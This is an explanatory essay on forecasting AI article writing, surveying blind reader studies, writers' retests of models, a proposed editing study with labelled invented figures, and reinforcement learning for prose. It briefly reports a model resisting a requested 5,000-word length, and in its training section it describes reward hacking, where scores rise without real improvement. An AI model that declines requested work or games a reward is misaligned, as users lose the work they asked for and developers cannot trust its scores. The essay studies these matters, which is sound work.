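These dates illustrate the effect of the pass mark and aren't forecasts for articles. The shares of 60%, 49.7% and 27% come from all 41 models, while the yearly gain comes only from the best ones. The calculation also assumes that models improve at the same rate at every pass mark, but the gap between the models of 2025 and earlier ones was about 15% larger at the highest mark. If the yearly gain there is also 15% higher, and the gap between the marks is right for mid-2024, the January 2031 date becomes March 2030. This version fits the study's projection for 2030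 better. It gives a 79% success rate on a 20-hour task at the start of that year, within the projected range of 78% to 91%, while the simpler version gives 72%.

An expert-grade article probably needs a mark above 9. A 9 means that a rater, who may have had only six months in the job, thinks the answer beats an *average* worker. Ho's articles compete with those of specialists, and he would have to put his name to the draft. Mertens and colleagues have no mark for work at that level, so a forecaster would have to guess what share of answers reach it today. If 10% do, AI would reach an 80% success rate on 20-hour tasks in December 2033 at the simpler rate, or in October 2035 if only 5% do.

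## How does AI writing fare when readers do not know who wrote it?

The workers in the MIT FutureTech study didn't know that AI had written the answers they rated, but they had no human answers to compare them with. Academics, newspapers and working writers have run several blind comparisons of AI and human writing, and the results depend heavily on who the readers were and how the model was prepared.

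### Imitating famous authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a preregistered test of the preference standard on literary prose. They chose 50 admired authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and had people and AI models write excerpts of up to 450 words in each author's style. The 28 human writers came from leading American creative writing programmes, and nearly all held or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts degree. They earned $75 an excerpt and had no time limit. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Both groups were given the same twenty sample passages by the author, description of the author's style, and detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt.

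Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and picked the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and picked the excerpt closer to it in style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained each author's copy to write the passages from the descriptions, leaving the originals of the test excerpts out of the training.

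They report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers pick the AI text in a share *p* of comparisons, the odds for the AI text are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the odds for the human text are (1 − *p*)/*p*. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 1 means readers have no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they prefer the human text. When trained readers judged style, the fine-tuned model had an odds ratio of 8.16. They picked it 74% of the time, which is a little under three times as often as the human excerpt, rather than eight times as often. The table gives both odds ratios and percentages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for the fine-tuned model, and the other percentages come from the formula.

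| Readers and model | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompted models | 0.16 (AI chosen 29% of the time) | 0.13 (27%) |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Prompted models therefore already met the preference standard for general readers on quality, by a modest margin, and failed it badly for trained readers. Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference, but their new preference on quality is slight. The confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.87 runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the AI text between 52% and 63% of the time. The estimate also rests on 30 AI excerpts, one for each author, each of which Chakrabarty and colleagues compared with three human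 excerpts.

Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 an author, including generating 100,000 words, and the imitations were no better for authors with more books to train on. So the prose of the 2024 models was limited at least partly by how their developers had trained them, which matters for how fast AI writing could improve.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report on the same 28 expert judges but fewer general readers (131). Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, and the AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. These figures are more extreme than the 73% and 58% implied by the odds ratios, probably because they count each pair of texts once, by the majority vote of its three expert judges. There were 150 pairs for the prompted models and 90 for the fine-tuned one, and the percentages match 124 of 150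 and 56 of 90. The 82.7% would therefore overstate the chance that a single trained reader prefers the human text.

### Why trained and general readers disagree

Both groups had to explain their choices in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning of the passage. A prompted model produces clear, orderly prose quite reliably, so it does well with readers who want that.

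The experts also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. General readers' average preference for AI is real, since it shows up over thousands of judgments, but one reader's choice barely helps predict another's.

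Trained readers seem to have disliked the habits that make AI prose recognisable. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the more likely Pangram rated a text to be AI-written, the less trained readers liked it. This link was much weaker among general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues give clichés as the main example of such habits, but the density of clichés accounts for only 16% of the link between detection and trained readers' dislike. All three features they measured account for 25%, so most of the link is still unexplained.

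For an article, it isn't obvious whether a forecaster should go by the preferences of general readers or trained judges. Readers of a newsletter about AI want to follow the argument easily, so general readers' taste for clarity suits an explainer better than a literary novel. But an editor deciding whether to publish is more like the trained judges, and one who has read a few hundred AI drafts will notice the habits of AI writing at once. AI could meet the preference standard years earlier for one group than for the other.

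Chakrabarty and Dhillon then told the writers which of their preferred texts had come from AI, and interviewed 21 of the writers. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some questioned the criteria they had used to judge, and some decided that the point of writing lay in the process and intention rather than the quality of the result. These reactions are reasonable, but a judge who changes the criteria after learning which texts came from AI can prevent a forecast from ever being counted as correct. Judges should therefore write down what counts as success before they see the texts.

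### A newspaper quiz with 86,000 readers

In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson that asked readers which of two passages they preferred. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI text, a result that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite in support of their own. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on LessWrong, the quiz had five pairs of passages and the AI was Claude Opus 4.5. Ho had found a newsletter article by the same model unusable a month earlier.

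The two results are easier to reconcile given how the passages were produced. The *Times* told readers that it had asked AI to pick an existing piece of strong writing and then write its own version (quoted in mleddy, 2026, *AI or Humans?*). Claude therefore only had to rework a skilled writer's finished passage. mleddy also objects that not all the human samples were especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them.

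With 86,000 readers, the 54% is a precise measure of preferences on these five pairs, but five other pairs could easily have given 45% or 60%, so it's a poor measure of how people feel about AI prose in general. Readers split evenly on the passage from Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood Meridian*. A commenter on the LessWrong post quotes the *Times* telling readers who mostly chose AI that their choice didn't make AI "better" at writing than humans but suggested that the gap was closing.

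### Telling the two apart

Readers in the quiz and the imitation study judged which text was better. The indistinguishability standard instead requires testing whether readers can identify the author.

*Bot or not*, a paper by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, compared three short stories by human authors, published in a respected literary magazine or a collection, with three matching stories by ChatGPT, according to TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi*. In the first experiment, 1,682 people each read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. They rated the AI stories higher on both.

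In two further experiments, 424 and 481 people read one human story and one AI story and guessed which was which. The first group was right 39.93% of the time and the second 51.97%. News reports generally concluded that people can't tell the difference, which fits the second group but not the first. With 424 readers, a score of 40% is too far below half to be chance. Those readers noticed some real difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing their answers would have given the right one 60% of the time. By a strict reading of the standard, the first group's stories were distinguishable.

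Weisberg's explanation is that readers who expect a machine to be stiff or confusing take AI stories for human ones because the AI stories are clearer and more direct. AI stories tend to state their main message outright, while the human stories left readers to infer it from what the characters said and did. People who said they knew AI tools well were better at guessing who wrote each story, but people who said they knew fiction well were not. Weisberg thinks experienced users recognise habits such as frequent dashes.

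Richard Hanania, a political writer, ran a test much closer to the one an article would face (Hanania, *Can AI Replace Me Already?*). He wrote two short op-eds and had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT write their own versions of each. In May 2026 he asked his followers on X and Substack which of the three versions of each was his. The first op-ed, about 700 words long, argued that the Senate candidate Graham Platner was a sign that Democrats were following Republicans towards populism. The second, 400 to 500 words long, was about whether the "abundance" movement could get Democratic states to build more housing. He told the models the topic, opinions, comparisons and most of the arguments, and left them the wording, structure and any extra points.

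Of 613 people who answered about the first op-ed, 67% picked the right option. For the second, 47% of 592 did. These scores can't be compared directly with Villanova's, because guessing would give 33% with the op-eds' three options but 50% with Villanova's two. One way to compare them is to assume that some readers recognise the author and the rest guess at random. If the score is *s* and guessing gives *g*, the share who recognise the author is (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). The table also includes a quiz by the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), which received nearly 1,500 responses. It asked readers whether the openings of five news stories came from a news organisation or from ChatGPT.

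| Test | Score from guessing | Actual score | Share who recognise the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJR, openings of news stories | 50% | 59.87% | 20% |
| Villanova, first group | 50% | 39.93% | below zero |
| Villanova, second group | 50% | 51.97% | 4% |
| Hanania, op-ed on populism | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Hanania, op-ed on housing | 33% | 47% | 20% |

Hanania's readers did better than the others on the first op-ed, partly because of an aside he wrote. While listing Platner's scandals, he said that some of the candidate's remarks about women who allege sexual assault didn't generally bother him. He thought this gave him away, because an AI would be unlikely to volunteer such an opinion, and at least one respondent cited it. He considered cutting it but left it in to see how AI does under real conditions. The prompt contained most of his arguments but not that aside.

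Hanania mentions no such giveaway in the housing op-ed, and Claude's version came close to his. It got 38% of the votes and ChatGPT's only 16%, so the assumption of random guessing doesn't hold well here. Among people who picked either Hanania's text or Claude's, 55% picked Hanania's, compared with 79% for the first op-ed. People who follow him could therefore barely tell Claude's version of the second piece from his. Regular readers did no better than occasional ones. Confidence mattered more. On the first op-ed, those surest beforehand that they could spot his writing were right 81% of the time, and those with no confidence were right 48% of the time.

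Hanania's test used only two op-eds and whoever chose to answer, so the difference between 67% and 47% could come from the subjects as much as from the models. Hanania also didn't ask readers which version they liked best, and a reader might prefer Claude's version while knowing that Claude wrote it.

### What happens when readers are told

Knowing who wrote a text can strongly affect how readers rate it, and a blind test removes that effect. In the Villanova study's first experiment, Sears and Weisberg told half the readers that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, and the label was sometimes false. Readers rated a story higher on both measures when they believed that a person had written it. AI stories labeled as human received the highest ratings, according to a statement by the publisher in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*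 (2026).

Justin Berg, of the University of Michigan, and his colleagues gave people the same writing by ChatGPT but told some of them that a person had written it. Those who believed AI was involved found the work less authentic and enjoyed it less. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but Berg says in the university's *Lit bots beware* that "nothing reliably reduced the bias". PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, which apparently describes the same research, reports that the penalty held for poetry and prose, and for stories about people, animals, aliens and robots.

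Experiments from before chatbots were common found something similar. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes one in which people read the same metaphors attributed either to a famous twentieth-century poet or to a computer program. When the metaphors were attributed to the poet, people found them more meaningful, understood them faster and came up with richer interpretations.

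Labeling articles as AI-written could therefore delay the date when readers prefer them, even if the articles are good enough. The length of the delay depends on attitudes to AI, which might soften as people get used to it or harden if they come to resent it, mostly regardless of how well the models write. A forecaster who uses the preference standard should say whether readers will know who wrote the text, and readers should not know if the question is about the models' ability.

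Book sales offer some evidence, though buyers may or may not notice AI. Chakrabarty studied more than 14,000 self-published titles and found that those with signs of AI sold less than human-written ones, as Holloway reports in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*. This seems to conflict with the blind tests. Buyers may avoid books that look machine-made, or a whole book by AI may be worse than an excerpt suggests. People who publish with AI might also put less effort into covers and marketing. Sales figures alone can't separate these explanations.

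The same penalty may have made Ho harder on the prose of Claude's draft, but it can't explain the draft's factual errors.

### From an excerpt to an article

Nearly all of these texts are very short. The imitation study used excerpts of up to 450 words, and Hanania's op-eds ran up to about 700. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that an excerpt isolates the voice and quality a writer has to sustain across a longer work. They concede that the models they tested couldn't keep a narrative coherent over thousands of words, but they think it's only a matter of time before models can.

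An AI that does well on excerpts can still do badly on whole articles, because a longer text has more chances for a serious mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI writes 450 words without a serious mistake 80% of the time, and that mistakes in different stretches are independent. An 1,800-word article, which has four such stretches, would then have no serious mistakes 41% of the time, and a piece of about 5,000 words, which has eleven, 9% of the time. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since they are likely to cluster in the harder parts of an article. FlowingData (2026) also objected to the length of the passages in the *Times* quiz, guessing that longer passages or articles would favour human writers for now.

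The fantasy author Mark Lawrence reached a similar view after his own blind test. He collected eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and the rest by him and three other successful novelists, including Robin Hobb. Readers couldn't reliably tell which were which and preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. But Lawrence (2025) is certain that with novellas of 20,000 words, the human authors would have won every time. He couldn't test this because few readers would finish eight novellas and few busy authors would write one for an experiment, so it remains an expert's guess. It dates from August 2025, and models have improved since.

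Hanania's best-known articles run 5,000 to 10,000 words. When he asked Claude for about 5,000 words on the future of the Republican Party, Claude first resisted, then proposed 3,000 and said any more would be padding. He published the result so readers could compare it with the article he plans to write himself, but readers haven't voted on it.

People also did much of the thinking in these tests. The AI received a detailed account of each literary excerpt's content, Claude received the original passage in the *Times* quiz, and Hanania supplied his arguments. Ho, by contrast, left Claude to work out what the survey data meant.

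Fiction can't contain a wrong figure in the way an article can, and an op-ed built from the author's own opinions contains few figures that could be wrong. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, which is a sensible check on attention, but 30 seconds is far too little time to verify a claim. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) is the closest of these tests to journalism. It uses 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news texts, some of them written by six language models. Participants couldn't reliably tell human from machine writing. They also judged separately whether a text seemed legitimate or fake, which measures how it looks to someone who hasn't checked it.

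The light-comments and outlet standards both depend on someone who answers for the text, and the readers in these tests had nothing at stake. The closest evidence to a test with real stakes comes from a literary prize. Digital Trends reports that readers online flagged three of the five winning entries in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize as AI-generated. A detection tool also flagged them, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. If the readers were right, professional judges chose three AI-generated stories for their content in one year, though short stories, unlike articles, don't contain figures that someone has to check.

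## Can writers make their own trend by retesting each new model?

Ho's Epoch AI post suggests that writers regularly retest AI on their own articles. Doing so might produce the repeated measurements that forecasters lack, but few writers have repeated a test so far. The best documented case comes from Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies.

### Two experiments at Platformer

In February 2026 a junior reporter there, Markianos, tried to automate part of her own job. *The reporter who tried to replace herself with a bot* describes how she spent 20 hours building an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a regular section that explains a news story and collects what prominent people are saying about it online. She gave it a style guide and many examples of the writing she wanted.

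The first two drafts went wrong for technical reasons, such as the agent running out of paid credit. The third was good enough to surprise the colleague who shares the section with Markianos. The next day her editor, Casey Newton, read a human-written item and the agent's item on the same story and correctly guessed which was which. Markianos thinks the commentary gave it away, because the agent wrote seven earnest sentences where she had written three wry ones. Early versions of the agent had also made up facts. Strict sourcing instructions fixed that, but the agent still sometimes linked a true claim to an article that didn't support it.

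Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that same week, so Markianos ran her agent on the same story with the old and new models. She had Claude Code rename the files and reset their timestamps so she couldn't tell which model had written which. She clearly preferred the newer model's version. Its headline was closer to her style, and it included three of the quotes she had chosen herself, although she would still have cut about half the piece. This is the best-controlled comparison in any of these writers' tests, because only the model changed and she judged the results blind. But it was one story and one judge, and Markianos warns against judging a model by a single day.

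About six months later she tried something more ambitious, which she describes in Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* It was an agent built on Claude Fable 5 to imitate Newton as a columnist and editor. She gave it nearly six years of Platformer posts, every edit Newton had made to her articles, and almost a year of the team's private chats. The agent's first column, about layoffs at Microsoft, was mediocre and spent too long on the wording of the company's statement. She then had Claude compare the column with Newton's real ones and rewrite its guidelines.

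After that, the arguments became more concrete. Newton accepted the finished agent's first pitch. The agent broke down and needed some help, but it then wrote a column on the White House's AI safety framework that Markianos thought was pretty good. She found the prose less formulaic than in February, though not dramatically. The agent could also use far more material. In February, too many instructions had confused it, and when she asked it to be concise, it left out the commentary.

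Accuracy was still a problem, with about one factual error every two columns. Markianos thinks that isn't much worse than a human writer's rate, but she doesn't say how many columns she counted. If she found two errors in four columns, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.8 errors a column.

The agent was much worse at editing than at writing columns. She judged about 70% of its comments to be off the mark, compared with 5% of Newton's, so she would have to read about three times as many of the agent's comments to get the same number of useful ones. She still found the agent worth using because it was so fast.

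The two experiments are hard to treat as points on a trend line because much more than the model changed between them. In February the agent wrote short items in Markianos's own style, and in the summer it wrote whole columns in someone else's. The second time, it also had a huge archive and a step in which it revised its own guidelines. The judging changed too. Newton and Markianos both compared texts blind in February, but Markianos knew she was reading the agent's work when she assessed the later columns. The improvement could have come from Fable 5, the archive or the revision step. Markianos could separate these effects by running Fable 5 in the February agent and Opus 4.5 in the later one, if Anthropic still offers the older model.

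### How much the tests differ

In *A small experiment in academic writing*, the historian Lucas Poy (2026) showed how differently two people might use AI for the same assignment. The assignment was to write 1,500 words on how historians have written about labour in Argentina before 1930, a subject he knows very well. He gave Gemini Flash-Lite, a very cheap model, a single sentence of instructions and got an answer in a second or two. The answer had no references, named only one historian, and dated the professionalisation of the field to the 1960s and 1970s, whereas Poy says the key period was the 1980s. He thinks most of its sentences would still work if the Argentine names were replaced with Chilean or Italian ones.

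He then gave Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, the same subject and length, but told it to spend 15 minutes on research before writing and to list any sources it couldn't get. After about 12 minutes it returned 22 PDFs, a log of its searches and a ledger that matched each claim to a passage in a source. Poy added six or seven PDFs he already had, and Claude Code wrote all the text in another 12 or 13 minutes.

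Both texts date from October 2026, so progress over time can't explain any difference between them. If a writer had used the one-line prompt in one year and the staged process in the next, the difference would have looked like progress in AI. Poy's two runs also differ in model, tools, instructions and sources, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Other testers put in far more work. In Future of Being Human's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing an academic paper?*, the academic Andrew Maynard describes working with Fable on a paper that extended his own research. He thought the paper was close to good enough to submit under his name, but only after nearly two days of detailed feedback and checking.

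| Test (all 2026) | Model | Task | Human help | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, February | Opus 4.5 | Newsletter article on survey data | Up to an hour, about forty comments | Ho, who knew the source |
| Markianos, February | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Short news items | 20 hours of building | Newton and Markianos, blind |
| Platformer, summer | Fable 5 | Columns and editing | Archive, edits and chats | Mostly Markianos, who knew |
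| Future of Being Human, summer | Fable | Academic paper | Nearly two days of feedback | Maynard, who knew |
| Poy, October | Flash-Lite | Academic text | One sentence | Poy, who knew |
| Poy, October | Opus 5.5 | Academic text | Staged prompt, a few PDFs | Poy, who knew |

No two rows of the table differ only in the model, so a line through them would mean nothing.

### The choice of judge

Even if the task and the help stay the same, the judges could still produce a false trend, because some testers start with strong expectations. Markianos was anxious about her job when she began. In *Let's see if AI can do my job*, Saul (2026) introduced the question to readers of his newsletter, Tangle, by joking that he and one other writer were about the only sceptics left. Two such people might grade the same draft quite differently if they knew where it came from.

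Judges also differ in what they know. In *My students compared my writing against ChatGPT*, Manzoor describes giving his non-fiction class at University College London one of his columns and a ChatGPT imitation, without saying which was which. Most preferred ChatGPT's. Many were from abroad and didn't recognise his references to British culture, and those who subscribed to newspapers were the least persuaded by the imitation. An outlet that wants to know whether AI can write for its readers should use judges who know those readers.

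Using AI judges would make things worse. Maynard later edited Fable's paper line by line and thought he had improved it substantially. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, he reports that Fable and many other AI models judged his version much worse. If they are wrong, a trend based on their scores would show his improvements as a drop in quality.

Edit counts, like ratings, depend partly on who editors think wrote the text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had researchers edit human and AI scientific abstracts until they were fit to submit to an imaginary conference. Only some of the editors knew the source. Editors who didn't know changed the human abstracts more than the AI ones, which they found more readable, while editors who knew changed both kinds by similar amounts. Expert reviewers accepted both kinds at similar rates. Good human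 writing also gets plenty of edits, so zero edits is the wrong target for AI drafts.

### A trend built from editing time

The translation industry has already turned this kind of judgement into a trend. Since 2011 the company Translated has tracked Time to Edit, the number of seconds per word that a professional needs to check and correct a machine translation. The Next Web (2023) reports that this fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in early 2023. At that pace it would reach the human benchmark of one second around 2028. According to Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, that is about how long top translators take to check a colleague's work that needs no changes.

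Translated sells machine translation, so it benefits from a story of steady progress. Its average editing time also leaves out sentences that needed no edits, which become more common as the machine improves, so the average misses some of the improvement. Still, the company had data from two billion edits and checked that the quality of the finished translations stayed about the same. Without that check, a fall in editing time could simply mean that editors had become careless.

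Nobody will collect two billion edits of newsletter articles, but a small controlled study can work too. In *DivEMT* (2022), 18 professional translators worked on the same English documents, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a machine's version, while the researchers recorded their keystrokes, pauses and times. A study of articles could be run along similar lines:

- Four briefs, each with its own unpublished data, ask for the same length and kind of article. Every model gets the same prompt, files and tools.
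- For each brief, an expert also writes an article without using AI. Nobody publishes these articles, so later models can't train on them.
- Each draft gets two rounds of at most twenty comments, the same total as in Ho's test. The person commenting doesn't know who wrote the draft and takes no part in the judging.
- Several editors, also unaware of the source, each edit one article per brief until they would publish it. They record the minutes, or give up if they would rather start again. Afterwards they guess who wrote each one, as Hanania asked his readers to do, which shows whether the blinding worked.
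- Two people independently list the factual errors in each draft.

A single checker isn't enough. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes professional journalists who used AI to turn articles into short news videos. AI introduced nine of the fourteen errors in their work, and the journalists didn't catch them before filming. One script included the meaningless phrase "training my own railings", and the journalist explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The study included only a couple of journalists, but missing errors in smooth prose is a familiar problem for editors.

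With two checkers, it's possible to estimate how many errors both missed. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

The readers found 14 different errors between them, so about one is still there. This is probably an underestimate, because an error that one careful reader misses is often hard for the next one to find too.

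The study doesn't need to wait years for new models. Like Markianos, the organisers can run older models alongside the newest one, provided that companies still offer them. They should also include one of those models in every later round, to check whether the editors have become stricter. The table shows what the results of a first round might look like. **All its numbers are invented.**

| Who wrote the draft | Released | Median minutes of editing | Factual corrections per article |
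|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | January 2026 | 1,000 | 21 |
| Model B | July 2026 | 800 | 16 |
| Model C | January 2027 | 660 | 13 |
| Model D | July 2027 | 520 | 9 |
| Experts without AI | | 90 | 3 |

An article like this takes an author about 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, to write from scratch. An author who only wants to halve the work would already accept model D's drafts, but one who wants AI drafts to need no more editing than a colleague's has to wait until the line reaches 90 minutes.

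The date then depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the four models falls by 158 minutes every half-year and reaches 90 minutes in November 2028. A curve that falls by 19% every half-year doesn't get there until August 2031. Both come within 3% of all four points, so we can't tell from them which is right. Translated's trend was close to a straight line for years, but it has to flatten at some point because editing times can't be negative.

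The two curves separate fairly quickly, though. For a model released in July 2028, the straight line predicts 192 minutes of editing and the percentage curve predicts 341. A second round of the study could probably detect that difference.

Editing time is the main obstacle. If two editors work on each of the twenty drafts, the invented times add up to about 410 hours, or a working week for each of ten editors. The four human articles would take another 80 hours. That is a lot for one newsletter, but ten outlets could each lend an editor for a week.

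## Will AI companies train models to write well, and can they?

Repeated tests would show how fast AI drafts are improving, but the pace depends on what AI companies do. Ho gives two reasons to expect slow progress. Fields such as coding pay better, so companies may not try hard to improve writing, and good writing is hard to measure, so they may not succeed if they try.

### The money in writing

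In his Epoch AI post, Ho estimates that there are about 1.7 million American software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of roughly $70,000. His count of writing jobs adds up government figures for writers and authors (135,400), editors (115,800), technical writers (56,400), and reporters and news analysts (49,300). Multiplying jobs by median pay, which Ho doesn't do, gives a wage bill of about $226 billion for software, about nine times the $25 billion for writing. Both totals are probably too low, because a few very high salaries pull average pay above the median.

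Companies could still invest in writing despite a ratio of nine. Suppose AI could do a tenth of the work in each field and customers paid half of what they saved. Software would bring in about $11 billion a year and writing about $1.2 billion, enough to pay for a lot of training. The ratio matters more if companies have to ration something they can't quickly buy more of, such as experienced researchers' time.

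Ho's count also leaves out people who write as part of another job, such as lawyers, consultants and managers. According to *Beyond Correctness*, writing makes up over 40% of people's interactions with language models. Writing in other jobs would have to be worth about $200 billion to close the gap with software. If the people in those jobs earn $70,000 a year and spend a tenth of their time writing, that would take about 29 million of them, less than a fifth of American workers.

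But little of that writing resembles an article. A sales proposal has to be clear, correct and short, and its reader has a reason to finish it, whereas a newsletter reader can stop at any point. Companies that sell AI to businesses therefore have good reason to fix the inaccuracies, stiff prose and unexplained terms that Ho found in Claude's draft, but less reason to make the writing interesting to people who don't need to read it.

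Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks AI companies have little commercial reason to train models to write well. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he argues that no company is ready to give up any ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. He also expects that people will never read most of the text AI agents produce, and he would find literary prose worse than plain text for most of his own uses.

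### What OpenAI has done about prose

OpenAI's record shows both effort and neglect. When it introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said that talking to the model "feels more natural" and recommended it for improving writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Ho cites this model as evidence that companies are working on writing, but Lambert thinks it shows that the market won't support such work, because OpenAI withdrew the model soon after launch as too slow and uneconomic.

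Many users thought GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, wrote worse than earlier models. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that its prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. He answered, "I think we just screwed that up." Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reports the same words and dates the event to 26 January. Search Engine Journal links to a video of the answer.

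Altman explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglects one thing to focus on another. Ho published the same argument about priorities eleven days later, but Altman is the person who sets them. He was accepting users' complaints rather than reporting a measurement, so nobody can tell from his answer how much worse the prose was. GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval, so a model can do well on a benchmark of office work while its users find its writing hard to read.

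He said that later versions would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks well above GPT-5.2 on Surge AI's leaderboard, but some of that gain may be the recovery of writing ability that earlier versions had lost, so it is a poor basis for projecting a steady rate of improvement.

OpenAI has kept advertising better prose. In October 2026 it promoted "more natural writing" in GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for tasks such as drafting proposals, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra*. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised documents that "read less like AI", with more direct writing and less filler, for fields like law, sales, finance and accounting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the phrase but attributes it to OpenAI. These announcements suggest that OpenAI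 is trying to improve its models' prose, mainly for business documents, but they are weak evidence that it has succeeded.

### How a score changes a model

Whether companies can succeed depends largely on how well they can score prose for reinforcement learning. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A scorer gives each answer a number, *r*.
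3. The method compares each number with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ, to give the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The developers then repeat this with thousands of prompts. For code, the scorer can be a set of tests that run the program. If two of five programs pass, the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The two that pass get an advantage of 1.22 and the others −0.82. The tests take very little compute and give the same result every time. A program can pass incomplete tests and still be wrong, but a badly broken program rarely passes.

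No such test exists for an article, so developers usually have an AI judge grade it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 to judge short stories and found that its repeated grades varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Five equally good stories could therefore get 65, 68, 71, 74 and 77 by luck. The last would have an advantage of 1.41, higher than that of a program that passed its tests. Dividing by the standard deviation makes pure noise count as much as a real difference.

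Random errors like these cancel out over enough stories, so they only slow the training down. But errors that always go in the same direction add up. If a judge slightly prefers ornate prose, every round of training makes the prose a little more ornate. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when the score keeps rising after the writing has stopped improving.

### Training against a rubric

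Giving the judge a rubric can make it more consistent. In *Writer-R1* (2026), the judge gives each rubric item a whole-number score up to that item's maximum, and the program divides the total score by the sum of the maxima. A text with 4 out of 5 for structure, 3 out of 5 for voice and 6 out of 10 for argument would get 13/20, or 0.65. The judge also writes comments, but the reinforcement learning uses only the ratio.

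Adding up items this way works badly for articles. With ten equally weighted items, a draft that got full marks on nine and zero on accuracy would score 0.9, but Ho couldn't use it. A developer could instead multiply the total for the other items by the accuracy score, but then the whole result would depend on how well the judge checks facts.

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate rubric to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write stories. The rubric awards up to 100 points for qualities such as character and pacing, and deducts up to 151 for faults such as clichés and over-explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the stories during training. In each group of six stories, five came from the model and one from a published anthology. The published story usually scored higher, so the model still had a better example to learn from when its own stories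 all scored about the same. The training used 1,388 human stories, took two days and cost just under $500.

The first problems were typical of reinforcement learning. Models optimised for the rubric's good qualities wrote purple prose, so the researchers penalised overwrought language. Shorter stories scored too well because the judge had fewer sentences to find faults in, so the researchers scaled the scores by length.

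Two people then rated stories by the trained model and by other models without knowing which had written which. They preferred the trained model to the original 67.5% of the time, and it tied with a model three times its size. The AI judge was more enthusiastic. Rajendhran and colleagues also publish ratings based on comparisons by Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that graded the training, and the chess formula converts these into expected shares of wins:

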